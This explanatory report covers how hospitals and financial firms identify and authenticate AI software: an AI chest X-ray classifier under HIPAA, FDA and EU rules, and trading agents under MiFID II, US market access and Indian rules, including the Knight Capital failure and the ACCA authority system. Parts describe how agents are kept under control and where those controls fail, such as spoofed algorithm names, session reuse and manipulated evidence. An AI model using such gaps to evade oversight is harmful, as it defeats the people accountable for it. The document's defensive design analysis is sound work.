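Many hospitals still send results in HL7's older version 2 format, whose only security feature is an optional field for user credentials. None of the 917 version 2 endpoints in the scan showed signs of using that field, and only 14 appeared to check the names of the sender or receiver. Because the format is mainly for writing data, the researchers assume that an outsider could have altered records on almost all of the endpoints, though for ethical reasons they did not try. A hospital that checks the classifier's certificate at the archive but accepts its score in version 2 format leaves the more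 dangerous step unprotected.

### Where the rules mean a person

In the United States, the Security Rule under the health privacy law HIPAA applies to hospitals. Its wording, which eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* reproduces, moves between people and machines:

| Requirement | Wording | Does it cover the classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | "persons or software programs" | Yes, explicitly |
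| Unique identification | "user identity" | Probably, since the rule defines a user as a person or entity |
| Authentication | "person or entity" | Probably, though the rule does not say that software is an entity |
| Automatic logoff | A session ends after "inactivity" | It can, but the risk it addresses is a person walking away |
| Audit controls | "activity in information systems" | Yes, whoever acts |

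The rule's definition of authentication is narrower than its requirement, because it covers only confirming that a person is the one claimed. A hospital should still give the classifier its own identifier and credential. Otherwise, the hospital can't show which software program used the access it granted.

The rule does not prescribe an authentication method. According to Bricker's *HIPAA Security Regulations*, the original proposal required at least one method from a list of biometrics, passwords, PINs, telephone callbacks and physical tokens. The final rule dropped the list, so a hospital can use a certificate to authenticate the classifier without finding an equivalent of a fingerprint.

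In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed an update that would extend authentication to "technology assets", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The firm reports that the department wants software to verify that an application "is what it claims to be". The proposal would also require multi-factor authentication in general, with some exceptions. The language on technology assets fits the classifier much better than the multi-factor requirement, which relies on the usual three login factors, because two secrets on the classifier's server would not be independent.

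None of this is law yet. The department moved its target date for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists the update under "long term actions". Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) predicts that the department will adopt only some of the proposals. In *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), the EHR Association, which represents software companies, objects that the authentication standard would require passwords to follow "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming a source. The existing rule stays in effect in the meantime, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security RULE NPRM*.

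### Device identifiers and manufacturers' duties

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the classifier as a medical device. Under its rules, each product needs a unique device identifier with two parts. The device identifier specifies the manufacturer and the model or version, and the production identifier includes details such as a serial or lot number. For downloaded software, the production identifier must include the version number, and the software must display the full unique device identifier at start-up or through a menu.

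The classifier's device identifier shows which product the hospital has bought, but it cannot authenticate the classifier. Anyone can copy the identifier from the screen, and classifiers running version 3.1 at two hospitals may display the same one. The hospital needs the classifier's key to authenticate it and the device identifier to look up recalls.

Since March 2023, US law has also required manufacturers of new internet-capable devices to plan for security flaws, supply updates and list each device's software components. FDA guidance asks them to build in authentication, protection against altered code, and event logs. These duties apply to manufacturers seeking authorization and do not require hospitals to turn on mutual TLS. Many machines already in use also predate them. Yaben and colleagues argue that any exposed service they found must be either an uncertified product or a certified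 one run contrary to its security instructions. They overlook devices that regulators authorized under older, looser requirements.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has its own identifier system, with more specific rules for software. A new algorithm that changes the device's performance needs a new device identifier, while a minor bug fix changes only the production identifier. Manufacturers must also specify the security measures a hospital needs, including protection against unauthorized access.

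The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software that needs an independent assessment under device law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists logging, transparency and human oversight in Articles 12 to 14, and cybersecurity in Article 15. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and Article 14 reserves oversight for "natural persons". Hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short if a missed tumour is discovered two years later. The Act originally set August 2027 as the starting date for AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it.

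### The classifier changes overnight

On the night of the X-ray, the supplier replaces version 3.1 of the hospital's classifier with version 3.2. The classifier runs on two servers, which switch at 2:10 and 2:55 and keep their certificates and client identifier. The archive and record system correctly accept every request, because the requests still come from the hospital's classifier.

Three months later, the supplier reports that version 3.2 sometimes misses a collapsed lung, so the hospital has to find the scans that version read. If the two servers together handle 20 scans an hour, they read 15 during the 45-minute changeover, including the one from 2:31. The hospital cannot tell from the update schedule which version read any of those 15. If the supplier hosts the classifier and the hospital last confirmed its version 30 days before learning of the change, the hospital cannot be sure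 which version read each of the 14,400 scans handled in that time at the same rate.

A certificate does not solve this, and neither does HL7's signed statement, whose required fields name the client but not its version. DICOM connections do carry a software version, but the sender declares it, and it often describes a DICOM library that many products share. It could stay the same when the model changes. The hospital should therefore save the following with each score:

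| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Image | The X-ray's unique DICOM number |
| System and running instance | cxr-classifier, instance on server B |
| Version and device identifier | 3.1, with the full code |
| Hash of weights and settings | The value the hospital checked at start-up |
| Score and alert threshold | 0.62, with alerts from 0.60 |
| Time | 2:34, from a synchronized clock |
| Reviewer | The radiologist, and the time she signed |

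The threshold matters because version 3.2 might raise an alert only at scores of 0.65 or higher. The same score would then have moved the patient to the front of the queue under version 3.1 but not under version 3.2.

The version field is only as reliable as the program that fills it in. Investigators can check it against a log from the attestation service showing which hash each instance had and when. DICOM reports can name an algorithm and its version, and a FHIR result can link to an entry for the device. In the widely used fourth release of FHIR, the field for who performed an observation accepts people and organisations but not devices, so a hospital that fills in only that field does not record the classifier.

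DICOM's audit format allows the active party to be a person, a process or a machine. But an operating system's process number is little use for identifying the classifier after a restart, so the log should also include the classifier's registered name. The proposed HIPAA update would help too, because it would require hospitals to keep a written inventory of each asset's identity, version, location and accountable person, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCR Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Modernize the HIPAA Security Rule*. Hospitals would still need to record the classifier's version with every score, because the inventory only shows what is installed.

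### Telling an update from a swap

A US manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain future changes in advance. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. For example, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain a model on images from additional scanners, provided that the new version finds at least as many collapsed lungs as the old one on a fixed set of test images. Version 3.2 would then need no new review if it passed that test, but a version for children would need one if the original authorization covered only adults.

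The plan cannot tell a hospital whether the file that arrived overnight is the one the manufacturer tested. For that, the manufacturer should sign a release notice with the version, its hash and the part of the plan it relies on. The hospital can then add the hash to its approved list before installation:

| What arrives | What the checks find | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 as released | Valid notice, matching hash, change covered by the plan | Installs it |
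| 3.2 with altered weights | Hash does not match | Refuses it a credential and investigates |
| 3.3 for children, signed by the manufacturer | Valid notice and hash, change not covered | Waits for FDA authorization |
| 3.1 again, after its withdrawal | Genuine software, hash no longer on the list | Refuses it |

The children's version is the hardest case because every cryptographic check succeeds. The hospital has to read the notice and largely rely on the manufacturer to describe the change honestly.

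Similarly, under the AI Act, a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment can count as a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. A classifier with fixed weights and the model version recorded with every score avoids that problem.

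### AI under a clinician's login

Some AI tools run inside a program that a doctor has already opened. Suppose a radiologist logs in to a shared reading station, and an AI add-on uses her session to fetch earlier scans and save draft findings. Both the archive and the patient record then list the add-on's actions under her name.

When an AI add-on runs under a clinician's login and a draft report is wrong, the hospital cannot tell from the log whether she wrote the draft, read it or was away. She may be blamed for a finding she never saw, or may blame the software for one she wrote. The add-on also gets her access to every patient's images, although it may only need chest X-rays. If a colleague then uses the station without logging in again, the log attributes the work of all three to her. This makes it hard for a hospital to track what each user does, which is the purpose of HIPAA's unique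 identifiers.

Automatic logoff limits the confusion between colleagues, but an add-on that keeps making requests might make the session look active. Monitoring for implausible activity can catch an add-on that opens 300 scans in ten minutes, but one that opens a scan every two minutes looks like a radiologist at work.

The add-on should have its own client identifier and key. HL7's signed statement works whether or not a user is present, so the record system can authenticate the add-on and the radiologist separately. It can then label the draft as the software's work, done in her session. She should sign the final report in a separate step that requires her to authenticate again. The log then shows what the software suggested, what she changed and when she accepted responsibility.

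### A correctly identified reading can be wrong

Authentication establishes which system gave a reading, not whether the reading is right. Version 3.2 can hold the correct key, match the approved hash, fall within the change control plan and still miss the collapsed lung in the X-ray from 2:31. A classifier can also become less accurate without changing, for example when the hospital buys a scanner whose images differ from those used to train the classifier.

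Reliable version records make faults in a diagnostic AI easier to find. Suppose radiologists disagree with 6% of 1,000 readings by version 3.1 and 9% of 1,000 by version 3.2. If the versions were equally good and read similar patients, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. If a third of the readings labelled 3.2 really came from 3.1, the measured rate for 3.2 would be about 8%, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The hospital might then dismiss a real decline. Radiologists also make mistakes and may defer to the AI's score, so someone should compare a sample of both versions' readings with later scans or diagnoses.

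## Identifying trading agents in financial markets

Since January 2018, investment firms in the European Union have had to name the person or algorithm behind an investment decision when they report a trade to regulators. The United States and India regulate trading software at other points in an order's path. US rules require brokers to limit what any order can do, and Indian rules require tags on orders from customers' own software.

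### How an EU order names its algorithm

MiFID II is the EU's main law on securities trading. Its detailed rules require exchanges to keep a record of every order and investment firms to report completed trades to their regulators.

Suppose the trading firm is a member of an exchange and manages money for a pension fund. Its trading agent decides to buy shares, and its execution agent splits the purchase into small orders. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017), the exchange would have to record these parties for each order:

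| Party | Example |
|---|---|
| Member that submitted the order | The trading firm |
| Client | The pension fund, by its Legal Entity Identifier |
| Person or algorithm that made the investment decision | TRADING02V12 |
| Person or algorithm responsible for execution | EXECUTION05V3 |
| Member that passed the order on for another member | None |

The firm names its own algorithms. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU, and *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, lists three conditions for an algorithm's name in a trade report. The name must be unique to one set of code or trading strategy, the firm must use it consistently, and it must be unique over time. According to the legal database Better Regulation, the execution algorithm chooses the exchange or other conditions of the trade.

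Such a name identifies a configuration, so all 120 trading instances would share it. The conditions mention code and strategy but not prompts or model weights. A new prompt can change an agent's strategy without changing any code, so a careful firm would assign a new name after rewriting the prompt.

The exchange can authenticate the member's connection, but the member's software fills in the algorithm field, so the name there doesn't prove which agent sent an order. If a research instance gained access to that connection, its orders could carry the trading agent's name. The firm can reduce this risk by giving each agent its own certificate and having a gateway fill in the field based on the certificate the agent presents.

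The EU rules cover only algorithms inside the regulated firm. For trade reports, they cover an algorithm only if it also invests the firm's own money, or a client's money under a mandate to make that client's investment decisions. If a private customer's agent sends orders through a broker, the exchange's record names the broker and the customer but not the agent, so customers' own agents are the hardest for regulators to trace.

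These requirements are likely to last for some time. *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026), published in July by ESMA, the EU's markets authority, recommends eventually merging several overlapping reporting systems into one. Meanwhile, ESMA wants national regulators to stop prioritising a few optional fields, such as the short-selling indicator, but not the two algorithm fields. It also plans to reduce the default period for correcting old reports from five years to three. A firm that found it had mislabelled an algorithm four years ago would then have to correct those reports only if a regulator asked. CMS's *ESMA* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the next steps depend on changes to legislation.

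### What US brokers must control

The US market access rule has applied since July 2011. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains what the rule requires of a broker that can send orders directly to an exchange:

- Its controls must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit.
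- They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price, their size or their similarity to earlier orders.
- The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

None of the provisions the SEC cites requires an order to identify the algorithm that produced it. The controls apply whether the order came from a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent. Because the credit limit covers each customer's total, it also catches an agent that builds a large position from many small orders.

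### India's tags and the second factor

SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from India's securities regulator, covers private investors whose software trades through a broker's programming interface, the case that the EU rules miss. Every order from this software must carry an identifier issued by the exchange, according to Tax Management India's *New SEBI Framework Requires Exchange Registration and Two-Factor Authentication* (2025). RegAlert (2025) adds that brokers must use OAuth and two-factor authentication.

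The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) sets different rules depending on who wrote the trading software. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) requires algorithms from outside providers to run on the broker's servers. A provider that does not disclose an algorithm's logic must register as a research analyst and keep a report on that algorithm. Customers who write their own software can run it themselves, but only from a fixed network address. They must register the algorithm with the exchange if it exceeds NSE's threshold of ten orders a second.

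Below the threshold, orders carry a standard tag. On NSE, the tag for orders from customers' interfaces and from brokers' web and mobile platforms begins with twelve 4s. Because many customers share the tag, it shows that software sent the order, but not which software. The exchange has to rely on the broker's records to find the customer.

Software cannot supply an independent second factor from its own server, so the customer has to supply it, most practically when opening a session. The agent then trades with the resulting OAuth token. The login is evidence that the customer was present when the session opened, but not that the same program is still sending the orders hours later. The fixed IP address makes a stolen token harder to use elsewhere, but it does not distinguish between customers whose algorithms run on the broker's server, because all their orders come from the broker's address.

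SEBI first set 1 August 2025 as the starting date, then moved it to 1 October at the request of brokers and software vendors. On 30 September, SEBI (2025) extended the timeline again.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, sent millions of orders that nobody wanted. The SEC traced the fault to its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges:

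1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded so that it knew when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function.
2. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The new code used the same signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
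3. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying that signal started Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, it kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's request.
4. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers, and further customer orders then started Power Peg there too.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold short, and lost more than $460 million. It later paid $12 million to settle charges in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

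Knight's own router sent every order, so a check on the sender's key would have accepted them all. Labelling each order with an algorithm's name might even have misled investigators. Nobody knew that Power Peg was running, so the orders would probably have carried the new code's name.

Attestation could have helped if each server had needed an approved software hash to get its credential. The eighth server would then have failed the check, provided that Knight had already removed the old version from its approved list. Firms often accept both versions during a staged update, which would have let the eighth server pass. If the same fault had been in the new release, attestation would have missed it, because all eight servers would have had the approved hash. The SEC suggested a cheaper precaution, a written procedure requiring someone to double-check the installation.

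### Pre-trade limits and kill switches

A pre-trade limit can block an order without anyone knowing why the order is wrong. Knight Capital's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of single orders would not have stopped them. A limit on the total position would have worked much better. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could block orders. If the positions grew evenly, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

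Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The router also had no adequate check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. Such a check could have detected that 212 requests were turning into millions of orders. Starting at 8:01 that morning, before trading began, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

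EU rules require firms to set limits on an algorithm before they deploy it. *Controlled deployment of algorithms* (2020) lists limits on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and the number of exchanges it uses. India's exchange bans algorithmic market orders, which trade at whatever price is available.

A kill switch lets a firm cancel all of an algorithm's unexecuted orders at once, which revoking its credential may not do. Under the EU's *General organisational requirements*, compliance staff must have direct access to the kill switch or be able at all times to reach someone who does. Knight had no procedure for halting its router when the router itself malfunctioned.

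But a person is much slower than the software. At Knight's average rate, a switch pressed after one minute would have left about $150 million of unwanted positions, far less than $6.65 billion but still 75 times the account's limit. The switch also can't undo completed trades. If an agent has bought shares and is waiting to sell others to balance the risk, stopping it leaves the firm exposed until somebody completes those sales. Automatic limits should therefore act first, and the person who uses the switch needs authority to deal with the remaining positions.

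### Authority that changes with the market

A limit that is sensible on a quiet day may be too high in a market crash. Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), the system that Shajari's epoch numbers come from, adjusts an agent's authority while the agent is running. ACCA relies on other software to authenticate the agent first.

The agent's owner first declares a ceiling, $A$, the most that the agent may ever do. The system then collects evidence about the agent, such as the results of earlier tests. It uses a piece of evidence $e$ only if it is valid, meaning genuine and not expired, and applicable, meaning that the conditions under which someone gathered it still hold. With $X_t$ as the state of the agent and the market at time $t$, the usable evidence is

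$$E_t^* = \{\, e : \text{Valid}(e,t) \wedge \text{Applicable}(e,X_t) \,\}$$

A test in calm markets is still genuine during a crash, but it is no longer a good guide to how the agent will behave. The usable evidence supports a set of claims, $C_t$, for example that the agent can trade safely without supervision. A policy, $P$, then determines the effective authority, which is what the agent may do now:

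$$A_{\text{eff}} = F(A, X_t, E_t^*, C_t, P), \qquad A_{\text{eff}} \preceq A$$

The second expression means that effective authority can never permit anything outside the ceiling. Each time effective authority changes, up or down, the system adds one to the epoch number.

The earlier example of an order approved under epoch 41 shows how these parts work together. With dollar limits taken from one of the tests, it could run like this:

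1. The agent may place live orders of up to $10,000 because it has passed tests in normal markets. It requests an order for $8,000. The system approves the order, marks it with epoch 41 and puts it in a queue.
2. Prices begin to swing more widely than they did in any of the tests. The test results are still valid but no longer apply.
3. The claim that the agent can trade safely loses its support. Under the policy, the agent may now only propose simulated orders of up to $1,000, and the epoch becomes 42.
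4. The $8,000 order reaches the front of the queue. The gateway compares 41 with 42 and rejects it.

Nobody has changed the agent, its key or the policy. The agent can request the order again, but the system will refuse it under the new limit. The gateway also rejects all other orders approved under epoch 41, even those the new limit would allow, because a single epoch number covers all of the agent's authority. If volatility hovers around the threshold, the agent could repeatedly lose its waiting orders.

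The epoch doesn't detect the opposite case, in which one order loses its approval but the agent keeps its general authority, such as when a compliance officer withdraws clearance for only the $8,000 order. ACCA has an optional second version number for this case, but Shajari has not yet built it into the prototype.

Shajari added the system to an open-source trading program with a simulated broker and tested six situations:

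| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Orders inside and outside the agent's declared permissions | The share order went through; the system refused an options order and an unknown kind of trade |
| A different model replaces the tested one | Authority shrank |
| The market becomes unfamiliar, then returns to normal | The limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading ended; both recovered later |
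| Two policies use the same evidence | One allowed $1,000 and no live trading, the other $5,000 with live trading |
| Someone changes the dashboard's colour theme | Authority and epoch stayed the same |
| An approval from epoch 1 arrives in epoch 2 | The gateway rejected it before it reached the broker |

The ceiling in the third test was $30,000, so even in normal conditions the policy allowed only a third of what the owner had declared. The fourth test shows that ACCA does not determine how much risk is acceptable, so someone still has to decide that when writing the policy.

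All 93 programmed checks passed, 48 of them for trading. Shajari wrote the framework, the software and the scenarios, and has patent applications pending on related ideas. Shajari acknowledges that the results do not show how often the system would decide correctly in practice. They cover one field, and the tests supplied each market change directly, so they do not measure how quickly a monitor would notice a crash. The last test sent the old approval directly to the gateway instead of through a queue. A real exchange would not check epochs, so a change just after the gateway's final check would come too late to stop the order.

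Shajari has not compared ACCA with a well-designed simpler system. A firm could write one rule that cuts the limit when volatility passes a threshold, and let every approval expire after a few seconds. That would probably give most of the same protection in the epoch-41 example. ACCA could be more useful when many permissions depend on many pieces of evidence, but somebody has to record those connections correctly.

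An attacker could also use ACCA to stop an agent from trading. Shajari warns that false or misleading evidence could repeatedly reduce an agent's authority. In a market, a rival might be able to do this without false evidence, because a few trades in a rarely traded share could push the share's volatility above the threshold.

### Which checks fit the speed of trading

A check that delays an order by a millisecond makes the fastest trading agents too slow to compete but makes no practical difference to slower ones. The table compares a fast program that reacts to a price in 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) with an agent whose language model takes two seconds to decide. The first three timings come from Shajari and the others from the cloud gateway in *Sovereign Execution Broker*.

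| Check | Time in microseconds | Added to the fast program's time | Added to the agent's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare epoch numbers | 0.08 | 0.8% | Negligible |
| Check declared permissions | 0.47 | 4.7% | Negligible |
| Recalculate authority | 3.6 | 36% | Negligible |
| Verify a signature and related details | Under 300 | Up to 30 times | Under 0.02% |
| Complete gateway check, Kubernetes | 28,000 | 2,800 times | 1.4% |
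| Complete gateway check, Amazon's cloud | 137,000 | 13,700 times | 6.9% |

Shajari's timings should be treated as minimums, because they exclude network and storage delays and come from a version of the prototype for security operations, not from the trading path. Even so, the table suggests that the agent has time for every check before each order, while the fast program has time only for simple comparisons in the gateway's own memory. An Indian retail algorithm at the threshold of ten orders a second has 100 milliseconds per order. If it waits for each check to finish, it could use the Kubernetes gateway but not the one on Amazon's cloud.

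Adding processors lets a firm check more orders but does not shorten the wait for each one. Knight's router averaged nearly 1,500 trades a second. Checking signatures at that rate, with each check taking 0.3 milliseconds, would occupy less than half of one processor core but would still delay every order by 0.3 milliseconds.

Slow checks therefore belong at the start of a session. The customer completes the second factor, the firm attests the software, and the agent and broker authenticate each other with mutual TLS. The connection then protects each message with a shared session key, which is much faster than signing each one. If the firm opens a separate connection for each algorithm, the broker can also tie the algorithm's name to the certificate then.

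A firm has to check limits on price, size and total position before every order, and compare epochs too if it uses ACCA. Slower agents can also sign the content of each order. For high-risk actions, Sreenivasulu Gajula, an engineer at the investment company Fidelity, recommends approval by a person or by a second program that follows fixed rules. Only the program could keep up with a fast trading agent. Gajula, interviewed by Cooper for BCS, the UK's computing institute, bases the recommendation on experience with ordinary financial software, not autonomous agents.

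Behaviour monitoring, repeated attestation and the recalculation of authority can run alongside trading without delaying orders, but the firm then risks sending bad orders before a check catches the problem. At Knight Capital's average rate during its 2012 trading failure, a monitor that checked once a second could have let through nearly 1,500 trades and about $2.5 million of unwanted positions before it reacted. For any limit that it must not exceed, the firm therefore has to block the order before it leaves.
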